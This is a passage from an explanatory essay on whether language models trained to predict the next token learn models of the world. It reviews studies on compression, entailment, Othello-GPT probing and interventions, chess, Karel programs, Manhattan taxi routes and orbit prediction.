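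Real text depends on many things at once, and tracking the probability of every combination of them would require an enormous representation. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources into one stream of 432 possible tokens, without marking which parts of a token came from which source. Tracking probabilities for every combination of the sources' latent states would need 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately needs only 10. The trained transformer used about 11. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate tracking slightly inaccurate. The transformers still learned to track the sources separately first, and those trained with heavy noise expanded to a more accurate representation only later in training. A network that does not predict optimally can therefore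 have a simpler model of its source than perfect prediction would require.

In all these cases, the text only partly reveals its source. A four-state machine could produce exactly the same sequences as the two-state even process, and infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate any given stream of tokens. Accurate prediction does not favour any of them. An ideal predictor must distinguish histories with different futures, so the mathematics covers only the parts of the reality Sutskever says lies behind a token that affect what people write.

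### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's argument relies on the fact that any predictor can be used to build a compressor. The sender runs the model over the text and gives each token a code, with shorter codes for likely tokens and longer ones for unlikely tokens. The receiver runs the same model to compute the same probabilities and decode each token in turn. With a method called arithmetic coding, a text takes −log₂ q bits for each token, where q is the probability the model gave it, plus a bit or two for the whole message. The compressed length is therefore almost equal to the total loss. A million symbols of the even process take about 918,000 bits with the predictor that ignores history and 667,000 with the one that tracks pairs. The 2017 network behind the sentiment neuron, at 1.12 bits per byte, would compress product reviews to about a seventh of their original size.

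These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. Once that is counted, memorizing the whole corpus saves nothing, because a table that stored it would predict it perfectly but be just as large. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B occupy about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each, while 15 trillion tokens of text occupy roughly 60 terabytes. The model can't store most of its training text word for word, so it must use regularities to predict it. Those regularities could still be facts about the world, habits of phrasing or a mixture of the two.

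In a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023, Sutskever used compression to explain why learning to predict one set of data should help with another. Suppose X is unlabelled text and Y is the data for a task. A good compressor given both will use patterns in X to shorten its description of Y. The space this saves, compared with compressing them separately, measures what X and Y have in common. The sentiment neuron fits this account, because compressing unlabelled reviews greatly reduced the number of labelled sentences needed afterwards.

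The ideal compressor in this argument is the shortest computer program that outputs the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Sutskever proposed thinking of a large neural network as a practical substitute, since its weights are a kind of program and gradient descent searches for good ones. This analogy assumes much of what the second premise claims, that training finds a compact account of the data. Ordinary training also doesn't shorten the program, because developers fix the number of weights in advance and gradient descent lowers only the loss.

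### How much a good average can hide

The table for the even process shows that a predictor can ignore the latent state and still predict almost as well, provided its window is long enough. In written language, the error falls more slowly as the window grows. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* reviews estimates from the Bible, *Moby Dick* and other books, in which the extra prediction error from a limited window falls as a power of its length, with exponents between 0.4 and 0.6. At that rate, halving the extra error takes a window roughly three to six times as long, whereas for the even process two more symbols are enough. A table also becomes impossible to fill, since 50,000 different tokens can form about 10⁴⁷ windows of ten tokens. Most of those windows are nonsense, but even the sensible ones far outnumber the tokens in any corpus. A table can therefore do well on familiar phrases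 but will have no entry for most longer passages. To cover everything, it would have to be impossibly large, like the machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined with a stored reply for every conversation.

Another difficulty is that naming the culprit in Sutskever's detective novel would barely change a model's average loss. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has eight suspects. A model with no idea who did it gives each suspect a probability of 1/8, while a model that has followed the clues gives the culprit 0.9. The second model's loss on the culprit's name is lower by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.125) = 1.97 nats, or about 0.00002 nats per token averaged over the book. A model could lower its total loss by as much if it predicted 5,000 commas better by 0.0004 nats each. Solving the mystery may also help a model predict the detective's explanation afterwards, but a good average loss on novels still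 doesn't show that a model can solve them. A model might even beat 1/8 without following any clues, if it has learned that the obvious suspect is rarely guilty.

A defender of Sutskever can reply that the skills needed to solve a mystery help to predict much more than the culprit's name. Keeping track of where people were, what each of them knows and why they might lie also helps to predict other novels, court reports, news stories and emails. If keeping track of what people know reduced the loss by half a nat on one token in a thousand, it would reduce the average loss by 0.0005 nats a token, 25 times as much as naming the culprit would. I made up these rates only to show the scale, but the reply is a good one because it explains why training might reward the parts of detective work even though it barely rewards the solution. It doesn't guarantee that a network which has learned the parts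 can combine 50 clues from 300 pages the one time it has to name the culprit.

Andrew Gelman's objection to Hinton is about people, but it fits this arithmetic. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, he links the difference between his quick replies and his careful reasoning to William James's distinction between associative thought, which reproduces past experience, and true reasoning, which can deal with unprecedented situations. If conversation is mostly associative, most of its words can be predicted without careful thought, and an average over all words will barely reflect the few moments that require it.

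This doesn't refute the claim that an extremely good predictor would need understanding, because such a predictor would also have to get those few moments right. It also doesn't show that fluent talk is independent of understanding. In the comments on the post, Bob Carpenter recalls Herbert Simon's theory that people learn by compressing chains of reasoning into quick associations. Gelman can chat easily about statistics partly because he spent decades thinking hard about it.

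### What an ideal predictor's probabilities contain

The latent state behind ordinary text includes what the writer believes, so it is more complex than the one hidden bit of the even process. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) asked whether the probabilities of sentences reveal anything about their meaning, and focused on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat".

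They started with very simple speakers, who choose at random among the sentences they believe. A speaker who has said that John has at least two cats must also believe that he has a cat, and is just as likely to say that next as to repeat the first sentence. If the first sentence didn't entail the second, some speakers who said the first would believe the second to be false and never say it, so the second would be less likely to come next than a repeat of the first. A perfect predictor of these speakers' text has both probabilities, and comparing them is enough to tell whether one sentence entails another.

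Merrill and colleagues then proved a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief and so avoid saying what they have already implied. If x and y are sentences, x entails y exactly when y is as redundant after x as it would be after y itself. In symbols, the condition is p(xy)/p(x, end) = p(yy)/p(y, end), where "end" means that the speaker stops there. A model could match these probabilities without any explicit notion of truth, but someone who knew the formula could work out entailments from its predictions.

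The formula also shows that a model can predict well on average and still be far from perfect. It depends on the probability that somebody says a sentence twice in a row, which hardly ever happens, so a model can get that probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its loss. Estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text for four-word sentences, which is roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A neural network can instead generalize from similar sentences, but its low loss doesn't guarantee that it does so correctly here.

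Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on real models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On several standard collections of sentence pairs, the scores separated entailed from non-entailed sentences better than chance, and models with lower loss generally did better. But the difference in scores was mostly the reverse of what the theory predicts. The theory implies that people avoid sentences that follow from what they have just said, whereas the models gave such sentences higher probabilities than others.

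The theory's assumption about how people write seems to be at least partly wrong. When the team searched books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. The team estimates that the theory's idealized speakers would produce such sentences at least fifty times less often. Real people repeat themselves to explain and to sum up. The results are good evidence that models' probabilities reflect relations of meaning between sentences, and that the way they do so depends on how people actually write. They are weaker evidence about how the models compute those probabilities, since the test uses only the models' outputs.

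### Why a theorem about agents doesn't settle the matter

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result that resembles the first premise. If an agent can pursue a wide range of goals, including goals that take many steps, and succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent, then its choices contain an approximate model of its environment. Someone can recover this model by giving the agent carefully chosen goals and noting which actions it takes. For example, a goal might offer two ways to succeed, one that is better if an action usually works and another that is better if it usually fails. The agent's choice between them reveals how likely the action is to work. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent is more reliable and can handle longer goals.

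A language model trained only to predict doesn't pursue goals, so it makes no such choices from which to recover a model. Even if we treat each token as an action, the theorem gives no guarantee for agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. It also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, while the dispute about language models is over states that the text leaves out. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a good predictor, which already supplies the probabilities of the next token, also models the people and events behind the tokens.

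Predicting what will happen also differs from knowing what an action would change. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observations, from models that predict how an environment responds to actions. From a long record of barometer readings and rainfall, a passive model can learn that a falling needle means rain. It can't learn from this record alone whether pushing the needle down would bring rain, because the record includes no cases where someone pushed it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory of belief states to systems that act, whose beliefs depend on both their actions and their observations.

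Text records more than barometer readings do, because people often write about what they did and what happened as a result. Zhu suggests that predicting such text can teach a model something about the consequences of actions. The theorem may apply more directly to 2026 models that carry out long tasks with software tools, if they succeed at a wide enough range of goals. But those models were post-trained on such tasks, so a world model recovered from their choices would not show that prediction alone had required it.

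## Do models trained on game moves and programs represent the state behind them?

Perfect prediction may require a model of the source, but real networks predict imperfectly, so the only way to learn what they represent is to examine their internals. Board games, like the artificial sources with known belief states, make this easier. A list of moves determines where every piece is, so researchers can compute the board state after each move and look for it in the activations. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this reason. Its transformers' predicted moves suggested that they tracked the board, but the study did not look for the board state in their activations.

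### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a representation of the board in a model trained on a simpler game, Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board that starts with four discs. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the tile played at each turn, such as C5, and not the discs that flipped. Working out which moves are legal requires knowing the discs' current colours, which depend on the order of all the moves so far.

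Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each of the 60 playable tiles was one token, and nothing in the input indicated which tiles were neighbours. In games left out of training, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. A second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, made an illegal prediction 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network did so 93.29% of the time.

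Memorized games can't explain this. The team trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. On test games that were all new to the network, only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal.

### From probes to interventions

To test whether the trained network represented the board, Li and colleagues ran games through it with its weights fixed and recorded its activation vector at a chosen layer after each move. They paired each vector with the true state of a tile (black, white or empty), which a simple program can compute from the moves. They then trained a probe on 80% of these pairs to predict the tile's state from the vector, and tested it on the other 20%.

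Probes on the trained network's activations were wrong 1.7% of the time. Probes on a network with random weights, which still preserves some information about the moves, were wrong 26.2% of the time, and always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time.

A low error shows that information about the board is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. They list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for a pattern of activity to represent something. The pattern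 must carry information about that thing, which is the only condition probing tests. It must also influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be able to be wrong.

Li and colleagues therefore took a game in progress, chose a tile, and adjusted the network's activations until the probe reported the opposite colour for that tile, without changing the moves in the input. Later layers partly undid a change made at one layer because they also used unchanged earlier information, so the team repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth to the last. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If that board allowed eight moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

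The intervention reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network computes moves from its representation of the board, since training could not have supplied stored answers for impossible positions. The intervention also gives some support to the condition about error, because it made the network represent a board that its input didn't describe, and the network's predictions followed that board.

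### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes had failed, the more powerful probes might have been working out part of the board themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation, which is that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Black and White alternate, so a direction that means "black" before one move means "white" before the next, and no single weighted sum can pick out the black discs throughout a game. On the same network, linear probes for colour were right about 75% of the time, while linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time. This representation suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my" discs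 and "yours".

The discovery also made interventions simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues just added the "mine" direction for that tile to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the earlier method.

But the network doesn't seem to rely only on its internal board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 tiles could first be read correctly with the layer at which the network's top predictions first matched the legal moves. If the network always worked out the moves from the full board, the board should be readable first. From about the middle of the game, however, the predictions often matched the legal moves before the full board could be read, and this became more common towards the end. By then few tiles are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough,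 such as checking whether an empty tile has certain neighbours. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in late games as expected, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

### When a network has a board but doesn't use it

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained much smaller networks on the same kind of random games. A network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from it, about as well as from the first layer of an eight-layer network. Changing the board represented inside the one-layer network did not shift its predictions in the expected way, but doing the same in a four-layer network did.

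The network's activations contained information about the board, but that information had no detectable effect on its predictions. This may be because the probe reads the activations after the network's only layer, so there is no later layer to work out moves from the board. Similarly, a probe could read the board almost perfectly from the last two layers of the eight-layer network, but editing the board there had no effect. A legal-move rate of 95% therefore doesn't show that a network uses a board to predict moves, even when combined with an accurate probe.

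Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, were also concerned that probes can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, so learning the game doesn't depend on one design. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Prior training on ordinary text usually didn't help, and with fewer games it often made results worse.

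Yuan and Søgaard tested whether different models had learned similar representations, rather than probing for the board. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and found similarities of roughly 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but that is doubtful. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random play, models trained on that few games still predicted illegal moves about a quarter to two-fifths of the time. Two models could also be similar because both represent which tiles have been played, even if neither has the colours right. The study included no interventions that could settle this.

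### One network, several sets of rules

In all these experiments, each list of moves leads to only one correct board. In ordinary text, the same words can describe different events. "She made a killing" can refer to a death in a crime report and a large profit in the financial pages. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) reproduced this ambiguity by training single networks on two games at once, without marking which game each transcript came from.

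One pair was standard Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip. If a move encloses four discs in a row, standard Othello flips all four, while NoMidFlip flips only the two at the ends. Both games flip the same discs when a move encloses only one or two in each direction. A long sequence of moves can therefore be legal in both games but produce different boards, which allow different next moves.

The ideal prediction for such an ambiguous sequence averages over the two games:

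p(move) = P(Othello) × p(move in Othello) + P(NoMidFlip) × p(move in NoMidFlip).

Suppose both games are equally likely, Othello allows eight moves, NoMidFlip allows ten, and seven moves are legal in both. Since play is random, each shared move should have a probability of 0.5/8 + 0.5/10 = 0.1125. A move legal only in Othello should have 0.0625, and one legal only in NoMidFlip should have 0.05. A network needs information from both boards to get these probabilities right. The trained network came close, scoring 0.991 on Othello games and 0.983 on NoMidFlip games, on a scale where 0 is guessing evenly among all moves and 1 is ideal.

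The network had largely learned one way of representing a board and used it for both games. Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes on each game and used the directions from one game to edit the network's representation of the board in the other. This changed the predicted moves almost as well as using the matching directions. The directions for the two games differed mainly on tiles where the rules were likely to produce different colours. In the last layer, the likelihood of such a conflict accounted for 95% of the variation between tiles in how much the directions differed.

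The network still has to make different predictions where the games differ, and the team traced this to a small circuit. A sub-network in layer 4 produces a signal about the tiles on which the two boards disagree, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it on. To test the circuit, the researchers steered its activity towards one game or the other on ambiguous sequences and measured how the network split its probability between moves legal only in Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Without steering, the Othello moves received 48%. Steering towards Othello raised their share to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 made no difference.

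Disabling the circuit hardly affected the network's overall performance. The probability it gave to legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability it gave to moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. The circuit matters on a small minority of inputs, so it would be hard to tell from an average score whether a network had it.

Another variant, Iago, has the same rules as Othello but shuffles the tokens, so that each symbol stands for a different tile. The directions that represent the board in the network's activations had a similarity of only 0.03 between the two games, no better than chance. After the best rotation of one set of directions, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. The team then fed the network ordinary Othello games and applied a single fixed rotation to its activations.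 At any layer except the last, this made the network predict the right moves for the matching Iago games almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the network had learned the structure the two games share, and not only patterns tied to particular symbols.

The results were different for DelFlank. This variant starts from another position, lets players move next to any of their own discs, and removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal as Othello after ten moves, and at most about one after more than twelve. On longer sequences that are legal in both games, the Othello board could be read from the network with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. Steering the network towards DelFlank in its second layer raised accuracy for the DelFlank board to 77%. Steering in layer 5, which had worked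 for NoMidFlip, had almost no effect.

Keeping track of a DelFlank board in these cases would almost never have improved the network's predictions, so it would barely have lowered the average loss. As would be expected, the network largely failed to do it. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games, with one architecture and one random seed, so it is unclear what happens when a network has to learn hundreds of overlapping sets of rules.

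### Chess players of different strengths

The evidence from random Othello games was much stronger than the evidence from championship games. Probes on the championship network had error rates of at least 9.4%, and a later test of coherence showed an even clearer difference between the two networks. It was therefore unclear whether networks could learn good world models without huge amounts of artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship set was too small, and trained transformers on 16 million chess games between people on Lichess.

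The networks read each game one character at a time. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays roughly like a casual club player. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the network's internal representation of the board to remove a piece it was about to move. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%, but it also made the positions of some other pawns less distinct.

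The state behind a game between people also includes the players' skill, which isn't shown on the board. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the network's average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games and added the difference to its activations during play. This raised its score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The network had probably been predicting bad moves after the random openings because they resembled weak play, since the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games that way.

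This is a small example of what Sutskever claims about the people behind a text. The next move in these games depends on the player as well as the position, and the network learned something about both. However, playing strength is a single quantity, much simpler than a writer's hopes or motives.

### Did the probe do the work?

Each command in a computer program also changes a state that the program's text doesn't show. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used Karel, a simple language with commands such as "move" and "turnRight" that control a robot on a grid. They trained a transformer on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each program was preceded by five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran. The training text never included the states in between.

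The trained network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard probed its activations as it wrote, to see whether they contained the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at that point in the program. A linear probe scored 63.2% on a combined measure of the three, and a more powerful probe scored 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

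Such scores could also arise if the activations contained only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, and the probe, which trains on the correct intermediate states, learned to run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turnRight" turns the robot left and "turnLeft" turns it right. In a more drastic version, "turnRight" moves the robot forward. They worked out the intermediate states under the new meanings, then trained new probes to find those states in the original activations. If the activations held only the starting grid and the commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

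| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe | Most powerful probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Left and right swapped | 57.3% | 80.6% |
| Drastically changed | 53.1% | 76.1% |

The probes did better on the original meanings in every case, so the activations contain more than a list of commands. But the most powerful probe still scored 76.1% on meanings that the network had never learned, which suggests that a good part of its original score came from the probe's own computation. Swapping left and right is a weaker test than the drastic version, because it mostly produces a mirror image of the robot's path, which a probe could work out from the original path. Jin and Rinard call their method a semantic intervention, but they changed the meanings of commands, not the network's activity. Their experiment is therefore evidence that the network represents program states, but not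 that it uses those representations to write programs. The board edits did test for such use in Othello and chess.

### From games to ordinary text

These results refute the general claim that next-token training can only teach a network which symbols tend to follow which. They are weaker evidence about what networks learn from ordinary text, because tracking the underlying state is unusually helpful for predicting game moves. In an Othello position with 20 empty tiles and eight legal moves, a predictor that tracks only which tiles are empty has a loss of ln 20 = 3.00 nats, while one that tracks the whole board has a loss of ln 8 = 2.08. Tracking the board therefore lowers the loss by 0.92 nats on that move and by similar amounts on many others, whereas naming the culprit in the detective novel improved prediction only once.

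Games are also simpler to learn from than ordinary text, because the rules never change, every transcript is correct, and the whole state fits on 64 tiles. The networks get a lot of training on this one small world and seem to need it. After two million random games, Yuan and Søgaard's models still made illegal predictions about 8% to 17% of the time. Text describes far more kinds of situation, many of which come up rarely, and writers leave things out, make mistakes and lie. Karvonen points out that chess doesn't capture the ambiguity of natural language, and Millière and Buckner note that small research models can differ from large language models in training data and design as well as size.

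Size might help, since a larger model has more layers in which to build and use a representation. Li and colleagues hoped that their tools would work on natural language, but a probe has to be trained on correct answers. A short program can supply all of these for a board, while for ordinary text researchers can supply them only for the parts of the latent state they know how to label, such as the location of a city or the date of an event.

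## Can a model predict well without a coherent model of its world?

Othello-GPT developed an internal representation of the board and uses it, but the second premise, that training finds a model of what produced the text, requires training to find such models reliably. Two Othello games can reach the same board by different moves, and from then on the same moves are legal in both. A network might predict a legal move in each game, and a probe might read most of the board from its activations, yet the network could still continue the two games as if the boards were different. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for this kind of incoherence, and some networks that do very well on the usual checks fail them badly.

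### Same state, same future

The tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. In such a world, a model that allows exactly the legal tokens after every possible history also gets every longer sequence right. A model that is only nearly perfect at this may still get longer sequences wrong. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 doesn't track the board at all, but it goes wrong only once a column has filled up. If the board is 1,000 rows high, its prediction is legal in more than 99% of states.

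The tests therefore look at whole continuations, and count one as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and looks for continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The Connect 4 model has a recall of zero because it allows every continuation after every history.

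### Taxi rides through Manhattan

To try the tests on something like a real map, the team turned New York taxi rides into lists of directions, each giving an origin, a destination and the turns between them. The map covered Manhattan and had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The team made three sets of lists. The first used the shortest route for each ride, the second used the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third used random walks through the streets. The team then trained transformers on each set to predict the next direction.

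All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of the origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data. The models' coherence scores were much worse. The team then added detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random and letting the model continue.

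| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns should put a detour in about a third of them. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

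Part of this failure comes from the training data. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so the model had no examples of recovering from one. A model could predict shortest routes perfectly without representing how to recover or which other turns were legal. Still, a street map would have been a compact way to find shortest routes between new pairs of points, and training doesn't seem to have produced one that the model could use for anything else.

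The model trained on random walks is a fairer test, because its training routes included all kinds of turns. It passed the compression test only half the time but handled detours almost perfectly. One reason may be that the compression test is very strict. It draws 30 complete routes from the model after one history, checks every turn after the other history, and fails the pair if a single turn falls below the 1% threshold. With 50 turns in each route, that is 1,500 checks. If inconsistencies were independent, a rate of one in every 2,000 turns would be enough to fail about half the pairs.

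But the model's mistakes were not just rare, random departures from a correct map. Vafa and colleagues asked the same model for 6,400 routes between randomly chosen intersections, and about a fifth of the routes were invalid. They then drew the map that these routes implied, inventing a street only when a route required one. Some streets on this map ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below. When the team instead drew a map from correct routes, with random errors added to the same share of them, it was much closer to the real Manhattan.

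The training data mattered in Othello too. The team tested two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, and at least 97% of its games stayed legal even when the team replaced half of its moves. The championship network scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. When the team replaced 1% of its moves, 66% of its games stayed legal, and at 10% only 5% did. A game has up to 60 moves, so replacing 1% of moves would affect fewer than half the games, and about three-quarters of those became illegal.

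The championship network also trained on far fewer games, so the lack of variety in expert play may not be the only cause. Karvonen's chess network learned to represent the board accurately from games between people, but it had many more of them. The taxi model trained on routes with traffic was as large as the random-walk model and still failed after training on 31 million routes, but the random-walk model trained on 91 million.

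Large language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, scoring only 0.21 for compression. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about 2026 models.

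### From orbits to forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, dividing each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens. The transformer's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

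They then trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, to output the gravitational force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the positions, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law from the same data every time.

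A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so a model given only orbits can't work out the planet's mass, which it needs to calculate the force. This may make the force test seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for it by giving the model the true force at two moments in each test system, so that only the distance varied after that. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body noticeably affects the other, but the formula from its predictions was still wrong.

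Force is only one quantity, so the team also developed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It tests what a network tends to assume when it has to learn something new from a few examples. For a world with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

1. Choose the world model to test for, such as the Othello board, so that every history has a known state.
2. Make up a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1. Histories that lead to the same state then have the same label.
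3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories.
4. Have this copy predict the labels of other histories.
5. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, and measure how often pairs of histories receive the same prediction.

If the network's learning builds on the chosen states, it should nearly always make the same prediction for two histories with the same state, and often make different predictions for two with different states. For orbits, where the state varies continuously, the team used simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities instead of random labels. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

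On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not improve either score. It did help with other tasks that depend on the board. After fine-tuning, the transformer trained on games correctly identified which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from random weights.

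The networks often grouped together different boards that allow the same next moves. When the team fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on that board still matched those on the true one. These errors are surprising because linear probes could read Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly. But the probes only showed that the information was present, while the new test shows what a network most readily uses when it learns a new task, which need not be the whole board.

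### Why the orbit model missed Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained orbit model and found an earlier problem. Each of the 7,000 bins was a separate token that started with a random vector, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it had learned this only roughly. When the researchers plotted the model's representations of positions on a circular orbit, the circle turned into four fuzzy clouds. A model can't work out distances accurately from such a blurred map, let alone a force that depends on distance.

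They made three changes in a simpler setting, with one planet moving around a fixed sun. First, they gave the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Small errors then built up as it generated an orbit, sometimes sending the planet into the sun, so they added some noise to the past positions during training to teach it to cope with errors. With these two changes, it predicted orbits better than the versions that used tokens, but it still didn't represent forces precisely. The third change was to let it see only the last two positions. To see why this matters, consider Newton's laws over a short time step Δt, where a is the planet's acceleration, its force divided by its mass:

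next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)².

The first two terms need only simple arithmetic on the two positions, so the network mainly has to compute the acceleration. Linear probes could read the force from this network almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), compared with about 0.9 for a network that saw 100 positions. Probes could instead read the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network with 100 positions. That network had apparently learned Kepler's model, which fits a curve to the past positions and continues it.

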